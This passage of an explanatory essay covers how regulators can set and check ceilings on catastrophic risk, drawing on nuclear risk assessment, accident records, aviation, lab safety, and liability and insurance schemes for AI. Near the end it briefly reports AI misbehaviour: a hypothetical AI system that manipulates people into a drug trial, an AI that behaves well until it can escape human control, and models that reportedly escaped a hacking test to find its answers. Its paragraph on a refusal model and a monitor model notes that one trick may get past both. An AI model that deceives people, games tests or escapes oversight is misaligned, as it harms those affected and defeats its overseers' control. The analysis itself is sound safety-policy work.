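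The precautionary principle is broader. In most versions, governments should act against a grave threat even if they cannot tell how likely it is. Sunstein has objected elsewhere, as Phillips-Robins explains, that the principle can forbid every option. Research on new pathogens might cause the next pandemic, but banning it might prevent scientists from stopping one. The principle also gives regulators little help in choosing between precautions. No policy makes a pandemic impossible, so a regulator who looks only at the worst case has no reason to prefer better vaccines to stricter laboratory inspections. As with the delayed vaccine, the objection is weaker when only one option risks extinction.

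Another alternative is a fixed ceiling on risk, such as Russell's limit of a one in 100 million chance of extinction per year. Phillips-Robins objects that regulators would still need numbers to set a ceiling, and that those numbers would differ between hazards. For example, a 0.01% risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable, while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen leaking might not. He concludes that regulators might as well use the numbers for a cost-benefit analysis.

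A ceiling on the probability of a disaster requires fewer estimates than a cost-benefit analysis. The regulator still has to estimate that probability, but does not have to recalculate for every rule what human survival is worth in dollars. Under a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 a year, laboratories with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an escape would have to reduce it whether the airlocks cost $500 million or $5 billion. The ceiling could therefore force them to spend a great deal for a small gain in safety.

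Regulators could also combine the two methods, setting a ceiling on catastrophic risk and using cost-benefit analysis for any further improvements. Sunstein cites experiments in which most people chose to distribute goods and services to maximise the average, as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. He thinks it plausible that a sensible society would treat risks similarly.

### Reviewing inaction

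These methods are useful only if somebody applies them to the risk. Livermore, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the failure to apply them is a bigger obstacle than any flaw in the methods. An agency that proposes the airlock rule has to justify it to OIRA and perhaps in court, but it normally doesn't have to justify ignoring laboratory leaks, even if a rule would save 100 lives a year on average. People can sue to make an agency act, but the legal standard is so strict that they almost never succeed.

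Established agencies with clear legal duties keep proposing rules on car safety and air pollution. In 2022, Livermore found no comparable agency taking the lead on advanced AI or bioengineering. Politicians have little reason to fill this gap, because most of the people at risk live abroad or have not been born and so cannot vote for them. Phillips-Robins found no public regulatory cost-benefit assessment that tried to value preventing pandemics, bioterrorist attacks or harm from hostile AI.

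Livermore proposes that the president start a Catastrophic Risk Review by executive order. OIRA would lead it with a group of officials from other agencies. The group would identify catastrophic risks, invite public comments at least once, and look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs, such as new rules, research funding or laws for Congress to pass. It would begin with the backlog of neglected risks and then update its work regularly. Since OIRA is already short of staff, Livermore wants Congress to pay for more staff. Phillips-Robins similarly proposes that each relevant agency send OIRA a yearly plan estimating the likelihood and severity of catastrophes in its field.

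OIRA has pushed agencies to act before. Under President George W. Bush, it sent them a dozen public letters, including one urging the Food and Drug Administration to move ahead with trans-fat labels on food. Under Obama, agencies reviewed their existing rules and found several hundred changes that were expected to save billions of dollars on net. Livermore calls both efforts useful but admits they may have taken staff away from better projects. Both also mostly concerned agencies that already had the power to act. If no agency has the power to regulate a risk, the review could only recommend that Congress create it.

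The review would also need a president who wanted it, and since 2025 the White House has been moving away from cost-benefit analysis. In *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), former OIRA analyst Stuart Shapiro describes an October 2025 memo from OIRA's acting head that cut the office's time for reviewing deregulation from 90 days to 28 and let agencies leave some of deregulation's benefits unquantified. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported in January that the Environmental Protection Agency would stop putting a money value on health when it sets pollution limits. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, say the administration has told agencies to repeal rules without regard to costs and benefits, a major break with 45 years of practice.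 Shapiro concludes that this kind of analysis can survive only if it is done outside the executive branch, but Livermore's plan relies on the president and OIRA.

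## Whether a very low accident rate can be shown to be met

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can check whether a site meets it. This is hard for a nuclear reactor because the regulator has to judge its safety before it has run. Engineers therefore rely on probabilistic risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first comprehensive such assessment for nuclear plants in 1975.

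### How engineers calculate the risk

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) explains the method on behalf of the NRC. The analyst starts with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and draws an event tree, a diagram of what happens if each safety system works or fails.

Suppose a reactor loses its outside power once every 20 years on average. It has diesel generators, which fail 1% of the time, and a steam-driven pump, which also fails 1% of the time. The fuel overheats only if both fail.

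| After the power cut | Calculation | Times per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators work | 0.05 × 0.99 | 0.0495 | Safe |
| Generators fail, pump works | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.000495 | Safe |
| Both fail | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.000005 | Fuel damage |

The last row amounts to one accident in 200,000 years. A real assessment adds up thousands of such sequences. It usually gets each system's failure rate from a fault tree, a second diagram that divides the system into valves, switches and human actions.

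Multiplying the two 1% figures is correct only if the generators and the pump fail independently. If a flood cuts the power line and disables both systems once in 10,000 years, it adds 0.0001 accidents a year. That is 20 times the figure in the last row of the table, and it raises the total to about one accident in 9,500 years. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and adding a third pump in the same basement would barely reduce the risk.

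Something similar happened at Fukushima in 2011, when the tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup generators at once (Raju 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*). If each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

Assessments do try to include common causes, and the 1975 study had already shown that they were important, but it is hard to think of them all and to estimate how often they happen. The physicist M. V. Ramana gives an example in an article reprinted in The Asia-Pacific Journal's *Nuclear Energy and Risk* (2012). The French company Areva calculated that a total loss of outside power would damage the core of its EPR reactor only once in 12 million years. Ramana explains that Areva got this low number by assuming that the other failures would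 be essentially independent of the power cut.

### Targets and the accident record

Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences gives the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents that severely damage the nuclear fuel per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Such an accident does not necessarily kill anyone, since the containment building may hold the radioactive material in.

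The NRC's goal is a core damage frequency below one in 10,000. Siu and colleagues explain that the NRC uses this measure as a stand-in for its broader aim that reactors add no more than 0.1% to the cancer deaths of people living nearby. Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency recommend the same limit for existing reactors and one in 100,000 for new ones. The one in ten million that Russell uses is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's goal.

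Manufacturers claim to do much better than these targets. According to Raju, Areva puts the core damage frequency of its EPR reactor at about one in 1.4 million, and Westinghouse puts that of its AP1000 at about one in 2 million. India's state nuclear operator gives one in ten million for its Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam.

The world's reactors have had far more accidents than such figures imply, though researchers disagree about how many. Ramana counted five severe accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima. He also cites Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, who included less well-known accidents and put the rate as high as 1 in 1,400 reactor-years. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) counts Fukushima as one accident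 because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. The Chinese physicist He Zuoxiu, quoted in Nuclear Monitor's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, gives the highest count.

| Who counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Ramana | 5 | about 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| He Zuoxiu | 23 | 14,767 | 1 in 640 |

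Much of the disagreement is about which reactors to include and how much fuel must melt for an accident to count. Raju leaves out experimental reactors but includes two French accidents in which a small part of the fuel melted. Siu and colleagues report that Cochran used 11 accidents in one estimate and six in another a year later, after he had marked some as questionable.

With so few accidents, chance also has a large effect on the estimated rate. Rose and Sweeting calculate that their four accidents are consistent, at 95% confidence, with any true rate between 1 in 1,442 and 1 in 13,548. The NRC's goal of 1 in 10,000 is just within that range, so on their count the world's reactors may have met it, but the 1975 study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 is outside it.

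### Raju's test of the manufacturers' figures

Raju asked how likely the manufacturers' figures are to be right, given the accidents that have happened. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate λ, the number in T reactor-years follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly n accidents is (λT)^n e^(−λT) / n!. At a rate of one in ten million, 15,247 reactor-years should produce 0.0015 accidents on average, but Raju counts eight. He treated every possible rate as equally likely at first, then updated on the record, and found a probability of about 10^−31 that the true rate is one in ten million or lower. Counting Fukushima as a single accident raises that probability only to 4 × 10^−24.

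Reactors have become safer, so Raju repeated his calculation with an accident rate that fell steadily as the industry gained experience. The probability that Areva's figure is right was still only about one in 100 billion, even when he counted Fukushima as one accident. But he assumed that safety had improved at most fiftyfold since the first commercial reactors. Westinghouse's figure is about 1,000 times lower than the historical rate in Raju's count, so his result depends heavily on this assumption. It is very strong evidence that reactors as a whole have never been as safe as the manufacturers say their new ones are, but weaker evidence about a new design that really differs from the old ones.

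This is also the NRC staff's main reply. Siu and colleagues object that a worldwide count pools reactors as if they were interchangeable, although they differ in design, location, operation and regulation. Core damage frequencies in American assessments alone range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000. A worldwide count also doesn't account for the improvements made after Three Mile Island.

The American record fits the NRC's figures better than the world record fits the manufacturers'. The average American estimate is about 1 accident in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 0.19 accidents would be expected in the country's 3,840 reactor-years, and there has been one, at Three Mile Island. The chance of at least one was 17%, so the accident does not show that the estimates are wrong, though a single accident is also far too little evidence to confirm them.

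There is some evidence that reactors have become safer. In one of the two sets of records that Rose and Sweeting studied, the yearly chance of an incident or accident at a reactor fell from 1% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010. The other set showed no clear improvement. Nuclear Monitor describes a study of 174 nuclear accidents by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who found that accidents became less frequent and that the typical accident did less damage after Three Mile Island. The worst accidents followed no clear pattern. An operator can therefore get better at preventing ordinary accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophic one.

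The reply about newer designs also weakens the evidence that they are safe. If the AP1000 is so different that old accidents tell us little about it, then decades of safe operation at older plants tell us little about it either. In an emergency, it cools itself with water that falls from a tank on the roof and air that rises past the hot steel, which works without outside power for about 72 hours. This addresses the weakness that Fukushima exposed. But Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, note that engineers have much more experience with pumps than with this system. They add that if engineers have misunderstood how a reactor can fail, the mistake will affect both the design and the calculation of its risk.

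### Doubts about the measure itself

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that a reactor may not have a core damage frequency. The term refers to an average over an extremely long time, which settles on one value only if conditions are steady. A reactor's conditions are not steady, because the climate changes, earthquakes come in clusters, and engineers keep finding and fixing faults.

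They also argue that the standard calculation makes reactors look safer than they are. It multiplies the average rate of emergencies by the share of time the safety systems are out of action, as if emergencies were no more likely at those times than at others. Suppose a backup pump is out of action 1% of the time. Emergencies happen once in ten years while it works, but once a year while it is broken, perhaps because repairing it disturbs the rest of the plant. The average rate of emergencies is 0.109 a year, so the standard calculation gives 0.109 × 0.01, or one accident in about 900 years. The true rate is 1 × 0.01, or one in 100 years.

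Wortman and colleagues reason that an emergency can break a safety system but will not repair one, so this kind of error can only make the calculated risk too low. Plant records do not contain enough information to measure how large the error is. Other errors can make the calculated risk too high. Siu and colleagues report that early assessments relied on expert estimates of the rate of initiating events, and that these estimates were higher than the rates engineers later measured.

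The NRC staff do not claim the totals are precise. In older assessments that covered all hazards, the high and low estimates for a single plant usually differed by a factor of about ten or more. Those ranges left out sabotage, ageing equipment and most mistakes in the models.

### Finding weak points

A risk assessment can be useful even if its total is wrong. Before 1975, regulators worried most about a large pipe breaking. The 1975 study showed that small leaks could contribute more to the total risk, and four years later the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak through a valve that had stuck open. Assessments also drew attention to the danger of losing all electrical power, and in 1988 the NRC required every plant to be able to survive this for a set time. A French study found that a reactor could be about as dangerous while shut down as at full power, which led the NRC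 to investigate the same risk at two American plants.

Comparing the risks of two versions of the same plant is also more reliable than calculating the risk of either one. If an engineer underestimates the risk from floods by a factor of ten, the total risk estimate may be badly wrong. But the estimate of how much a new valve would help may be nearly right, because the error affects both versions equally. The comparison would fail for a change meant to protect against floods, and no comparison can include a danger that nobody has thought of.

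This may be enough for everyday regulation, since the NRC can use the assessments to decide what to inspect and which parts to improve. But to know whether a reactor is below a risk ceiling of one in ten million, the regulator needs the total risk.

### The rule of three

An operator could try to prove safety by running for a long time without an accident. If the chance of an accident is r per year, the chance of getting through N years without one is (1 − r)^N, which is close to e^(−rN) when r is small. Statisticians usually rule out a value of r if it would have made the observed result less than 5% likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, they can rule out any r above about 3/N after N years without an accident, which is known as the rule of three.

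Showing that core damage occurs less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, the NRC's goal, would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. The world has about 440 reactors, so this would take 68 years. Showing that it occurs less than once in ten million reactor-years would take 30 million reactor-years, or 68,000 years. The reactors would also have to remain equally safe throughout, although engineers would want to improve them.

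Shorter records prove much less than people often assume. Indian officials have described their reactors' safety record as impeccable. Raju points out that India had only 394 reactor-years of experience, which by the rule of three supports a rate below about 1 in 130 per reactor-year. Even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no accident in that time would be 67%. The 1975 study made a similar mistake when it called 200 reactor-years without melted fuel significant. That record could only support a rate below about 1 in 67, while the study's own estimate was 1 in 20,000.

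### Why aviation can show that it is safe

Commercial aviation is the best evidence that an industry can demonstrate a very low accident rate. In *Rational Accidents*, the sociologist John Downer argues that jetliners appear to achieve near-perfect reliability even though the limits of tests and models should make it impossible.

The certification target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours applies to each type of failure separately. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred such types, so the target for all its systems together is about one catastrophic failure in ten million flight-hours. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million airline flights in 2024. If the average flight lasts two hours, that is one fatal accident in about 12 million flight-hours, including accidents caused by pilots or weather.

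Airlines can measure this rate because they fly 30 million hours in less than five months. The world's reactors would need 68,000 years to accumulate 30 million reactor-years. Even airlines would need nearly 40 years of flying at the 2024 rate to test the one-in-a-billion target for a single type of failure.

A new aircraft has no such record, and engineers' predictions for it can be as wrong as those for reactors. In Raju's example, Boeing estimated that the 787's lithium-ion batteries would give off smoke once in 10 million flight-hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. Regulators found out quickly because there were many flights, and they could ground the fleet before anyone died because the failure was survivable. In 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of another Boeing jet in flight. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside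 it were empty, as Downer writes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. Even the two 737 Max crashes, which killed everyone on board, gave investigators evidence.

Airlines also learn from near misses. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) describes the crash of TWA flight 514 near Washington in 1974, which killed 92 people. A United Airlines flight had nearly crashed for the same reason a few weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a system for crews to report mistakes without blame. By 2017 the accident rate was about a third of what it had been in the early 1970s, although better aircraft and training presumably helped too.

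### Laboratories and AI

Like aviation, pathogen laboratories have minor accidents that are common enough to count. These include spills, needle injuries and torn gloves, and most of them infect nobody. But when Ritterson and Casagrande wrote, nobody in the United States was counting them properly. The National Institutes of Health had asked their firm, Gryphon Scientific, for the absolute risk of an accident in experiments that could make influenza viruses and coronaviruses more dangerous. The firm could only say how risky some experiments were compared with others, because too much of the data did not exist.

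The biggest gap was in human error, which the firm found to be the main source of risk. In its model, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Earlier public assessments had either left human error out of their calculations or given every kind of mistake the same probability. The firm found only one source of error rates that it considered direct laboratory data, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. It borrowed most of its other rates from nuclear power and aerospace. The United States also had no reliable count of its high-containment laboratories, which are built for dangerous pathogens.

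Ritterson and Casagrande proposed a national system for reporting accidents and near misses, modelled on aviation's. They also proposed spending about $5 million a year on research and tracking. Laboratories were reluctant to share reports, partly because they feared bad publicity and partly because the first laboratory to report everything would look the least safe. A federal advisory board recommended a database of such reports, but the White House guidance that followed did not adopt it.

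Better reporting would make the estimates for the early branches of a laboratory's event tree much more reliable. With enough reports, analysts could estimate how often workers injure themselves with needles and how often they fail to tell anyone. The last branch, in which an infected worker starts a pandemic, would still depend on theory. Showing directly that a laboratory has no more than one escape in 100,000 years would take 300,000 laboratory-years without an escape, or 300 years of operating a thousand equally safe laboratories without one.

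AI developers can cheaply run millions of tests, which laboratories cannot do. If a model refuses a million dangerous requests without a mistake, the rule of three supports a failure rate below three in a million. But this applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and people who want to misuse a model will look for different ones. A new model is also partly a new design, like the 787's battery, and may have dangerous abilities that earlier models lacked, so years of harmless use of those models would be poor evidence that the new one is safe.

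Common-cause failure matters for AI too. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and uses a second model to catch any that get through. If each fails 1% of the time and their failures are independent, one dangerous request in 10,000 succeeds. But if the developer trained both on similar data, the same trick may get past both. If the second model misses half of the requests that get past the first, one in 200 succeeds. The developer can measure this overlap by testing the second model only on requests that got past the first.

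## Liability and insurance when the loss exceeds what anyone can pay

Making the owner of a laboratory or an AI model pay for any harm it causes gives the owner a reason to look for dangers the regulator has missed, even when nobody can prove that the laboratory or model is safe enough. This holds at least for harm up to the amount the owner could lose.

### Shavell's model of a firm that cannot pay

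A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award, and so is not fully deterred by them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models how this affects the firm's spending on care. Let x be the amount it spends on care each year, p(x) the yearly chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and H the harm an accident would do. Society is best off if the firm minimises x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a firm with assets A cannot lose more than A. If A is less than H, the firm minimises x + p(x)A and spends too little on care.

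Suppose a precaution costs $200 million a year and halves a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. The accident would do $1 trillion of damage, so the precaution saves society an average of $500 million a year. A firm with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so it would save an average of only $25 million a year. Only a firm with at least $400 billion to lose would have a financial reason to buy the precaution.

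These figures assume strict liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If a court would have required the $200 million precaution, buying it removes the whole threat of a lawsuit instead of half of it, so a firm with $200 billion would buy it, but the firm with $50 billion still would not. A negligence rule also relies on courts knowing which precautions to require, which is difficult for a new technology.

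Limited assets can also lead a firm to start an activity it should have avoided. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a reactor that could cause billions in losses, because the company can lose only that $100 million.

Insurance could correct both mistakes, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. Full cover for the $1 trillion accident would cost $1 billion a year at a fair price, and 95% of that would pay for damage the firm would never have paid for itself. If the law requires the firm to insure, the result depends on whether the insurer can check the firm's precautions. If it can, it will cut the premium by $500 million when the firm takes the precaution, leaving the firm $300 million ahead after paying for the precaution. If it can't, the premium stays the same and the firm has even less reason to be careful than it had without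 insurance, a problem called moral hazard. Shavell's example is the training of reactor operators, which is harder to verify than equipment.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental damage that found a strong judgment-proof effect, in which firms take less care because they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause. One study found that compulsory insurance could help. But the simple model leaves out the future profits that owners would lose if the firm went bankrupt, which give them more reason to prevent accidents. If the firm is more likely to fail for commercial reasons than because of an accident, those profits instead give owners a reason to spend less on safety, since that spending brings commercial failure closer. Trout also cites studies in which firms with low profit margins had less safe products or more injured workers.

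### The Price-Anderson Act

The best-known attempt to insure against a catastrophe is the American system for nuclear power. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in reactors by limiting what an operator could owe after an accident (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*). The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the system now pays for one accident at a large reactor.

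| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The site's insurer | Up to $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Operators of all 95 large reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same operators | Up to 5% more, or about $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress finds the money | Not fixed |

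Operators buy the first layer from American Nuclear Insurers. They pay nothing into the second layer until an accident happens somewhere, and then every operator must contribute. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, listed the same limits in August 2026. The regulations also cap these payments at $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

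To deal with the judgment-proof problem, the regulations require each operator to show every year that it could pay its share, for example with a letter of credit or proof of enough cash flow. If it fails to pay after an accident, the NRC can pay on its behalf, place a claim on its property and suspend its licence. Operators must also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, which makes it easier for victims to collect.

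No American accident has come close to testing the second layer. The largest payout, for Three Mile Island, was about $71 million. The Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. European cover is much smaller. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, requires at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

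Some new American reactors will also have less insurance cover. Those below 100 megawatts are outside the shared pool and need at most $74 million of private insurance. The government pays for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not pay for damage above it. The size of the subsidy depends on how often such damage occurs. Suppose an accident at one reactor does $90 billion of damage, $73.7 billion of it above the cap. If such an accident happens once in 20,000 reactor-years, the uncovered damage averages $3.7 million per reactor-year. If it happens once in 3,700 reactor-years, Rose and Sweeting's rate for severe accidents worldwide, the average is $20 million. Both figures are probably too high, since some severe accidents, like Three Mile Island, do far less damage.

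Supporters reply that victims get their money faster and more reliably than through ordinary lawsuits. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that even without a legal cap, a firm could pay no more than its assets are worth. A cap well above that value, combined with compulsory insurance, therefore makes more money available for victims than unlimited liability would.

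Another defence is that the shared pool makes operators watch one another. An operator with a single reactor could owe $165.9 million for an accident there or at any of the other 94 reactors. If all the reactors are equally safe, almost 99% of its risk of owing that money comes from plants it does not run. But a careless operator pays no more than a careful one, so the pool gives an operator little extra reason to improve its own plant.

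American nuclear operators inspect one another through an institute they set up. Trout points out that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own, requires its members to join the institute. However, that insurer is separate from the Price-Anderson pool. Trout also credits peer pressure, the industry's dependence on public trust and the threat of government action. An accident that turned the public against nuclear power could cost an operator far more than $165.9 million, so the pool is probably not the main reason for the inspections.

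### When insurers reduce risk

Besides paying claims, an insurer can inspect a site, charge less for safer equipment, refuse to cover a reckless firm, or fund safety research. Trout (2025) examines when these efforts outweigh moral hazard. They can do so only if firms were already taking too little care, for example because they were judgment-proof, overconfident or racing competitors.

Trout finds the most room for improvement in catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers can leave a company whose product injures them, but people who live near a chemical plant can't put that pressure on it. The type of insurer matters too. Competing insurers hesitate to pay for research that their rivals can use for free, whereas a single specialised insurer keeps more of the benefit. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it covers, because it can coordinate a whole industry without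 any one firm controlling it.

The historical evidence is mixed. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though machinery was also improving over those years.

Insurance against computer break-ins went less well. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and demanded little security, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed the criminals. Trout acknowledges that some insurers' lawyers stopped outside investigators from telling a client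 what had gone wrong, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Insurers have more recently begun to scan clients' systems continuously and require basic protections.

Trout argues that insurers can price a rare catastrophe even with little data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, while the government estimated one in 20,000. Trout considers the insurers' figure roughly right. If a serious incident means a severe accident, however, whether the figure is right depends on which accidents are counted. He Zuoxiu's count of one in 640 supports the insurers. By Rose and Sweeting's count of one in 3,700, the government's estimate was closer, because it was about five times too low while the insurers' was nine times too high.

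Trout now works for a company that sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the 2025 analysis. That analysis finds little sign that the major AI developers are judgment-proof in the ordinary sense. It puts more weight on their race for market share and on the fact that each pays for its own safety research while competitors share the benefit. This may be right for an accident costing a few billion dollars, but no developer could pay for a loss as large as that from the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

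### Insurers' retreat from AI

For now, most insurers are trying to avoid AI risks instead of managing them. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. A standard exclusion for generative AI, which many insurers can add to general business policies, took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has proposed an exclusion that covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never use these exclusions. AIG said it had no current plans to apply the one it had filed.

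One reason insurers are retreating from AI coverage is that they can't see how their clients use AI. Another is that many clients depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, it pays about $100 million a year and almost never more than $130 million. But if the losses all come from a fault in one shared model, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The average yearly payout is the same, but the insurer must have $10 billion ready at all times.

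AI developers can buy only limited cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Specialist insurers sell AI policies to other businesses, but these pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client. Some large technology companies insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers its parent company. A captive helps the parent organise its own money but adds no outside money or independent inspector.

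CSIS thinks the government should eventually cover the largest AI losses, after first building a database of AI incidents and licensing independent verifiers. It also warns against copying Price-Anderson too closely. The United States has about a hundred large reactors in known places under one regulator, while thousands of unrelated businesses use the same AI models. It would therefore be much harder to decide whether an AI catastrophe had occurred and who should pay.

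### Proposals for AI developers

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages when an AI system does a small amount of harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe. Courts normally use these damages to punish especially bad conduct, but here they would make the developer pay for the risk it took, in addition to paying for the harm. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The injuries are ordinary, but the deception suggests that a more capable system might do something far worse.

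The scheme relies on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe, the extra damages for each would be $1 billion, which a firm with $50 billion could pay. With only ten, the extra damages would be $100 billion each, and the firm would be judgment-proof again. This firm could pay only if there were at least 20 near misses per catastrophe. Weil accepts that the scheme would fail if near misses were rare, as they might be if an AI system behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control.

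Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts would also have to guess how closely each small harm was related to a catastrophe. If their guesses varied widely, developers might gain more by spending on lawyers than on safety. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how difficult the guess would be. According to CSIS, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safety guardrails switched off, and the models escaped to find the test's answers. Nobody knows how many such escapes to expect for each one that causes a disaster.

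Trout's first proposal adapts the nuclear system. A developer would be strictly liable for AI events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and nobody else would be liable for them. Liability would be capped, and the developer would have to insure up to the cap. The 2025 version requires insurance only for catastrophic risks, encourages a mutual or other specialised insurer, and forbids developers from using captive insurers that cover only their parent company.

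The cap is a weak point. Trout suspects that raising it far above $200 billion would lead developers to reduce their activity rather than take more care. Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, not to prevent the catastrophe. No insurer could currently offer anything like $200 billion; OpenAI's reported cover is less than a six-hundredth of that. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects disputes over which events count as an insurable AI incident.

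Trout proposes a compulsory government programme for risks that no insurer can cover. The government would promise to pay for a catastrophe, and each AI developer would pay a fee for every large model it trained. Fees in the early nuclear programme depended only on a reactor's maximum power, so operators could not lower them by being careful. Trout would base the AI fee on risk, using a regular survey of experts that included the developers.

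To encourage honest answers, the government would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and also predicts what the others will answer. If 30% choose 1 in 1,000, but the experts predicted on average that 15% would, everyone who chose it earns a bonus because it was more common than predicted. People tend to expect their own opinion to be more common than others expect it to be, so an honest answer usually gives them the best chance of a bonus. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

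This method can reward experts for honesty but not for accuracy, so if most of them share a mistake, their honest answers will repeat it. Trout also acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The last proposal, from *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), spreads the loss across the industry. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to cover the rest. Each would then have a reason to watch its competitors, share safety tools and agree on common standards. To limit moral hazard, the others might pay only after the responsible firm had used up its own money.

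Friedman would divide the bill according to each firm's riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue. These mostly measure a firm's size, so a developer that spent more on safety might not owe any less. The other firms also have to be able to pay, and a catastrophe that destroyed confidence in AI could ruin them all at once. Friedman adds that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable.

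The table applies each proposal to the $200 million precaution, assuming strict liability and five developers with $50 billion each. The savings shown are those of the developers or their insurers.

| Scheme | Loss that someone pays for | Yearly saving from the precaution | Worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $50 billion | $25 million | No |
| Compulsory insurance capped at $200 billion | $200 billion | $100 million | No |
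| Liability shared by five developers | $250 billion | $125 million | No |
| Punitive damages, with at least 20 near misses per catastrophe | $1 trillion | $500 million | Yes |
| Government fee based on risk | $1 trillion | $500 million | Yes |

The two schemes that make the precaution worthwhile require someone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. A court would do this after a near miss, and a government each time it set the fees. If either underestimated the probability by more than 60%, the precaution would again cost more than it saved.

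### When nobody is left to sue

Nobody could sue after human extinction, and Weil notes that even a smaller catastrophe might stop the legal system from functioning. Trout points out that governments could not pay either, so a promise of government compensation would mean nothing. Punitive damages and fees could still discourage developers from taking such risks, because developers would pay them before a catastrophe happened.

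Setting a fee for extinction risk would require both the probability of extinction and a price for human survival. If a training project had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, the fair fee would be $600 million using Posner's estimate of that price, or $114 billion if each life were priced at the value of a statistical life. A rich developer might easily pay the first fee, but the second would stop most projects.

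If the fee was too low, no later accident could reveal the mistake in time to correct it. A developer that expected to earn more than the fee could also pay it and go ahead, however dangerous the project was. To keep the risk of extinction below a fixed limit, a government would have to forbid projects that exceeded that limit.

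## How nuclear operators police one another

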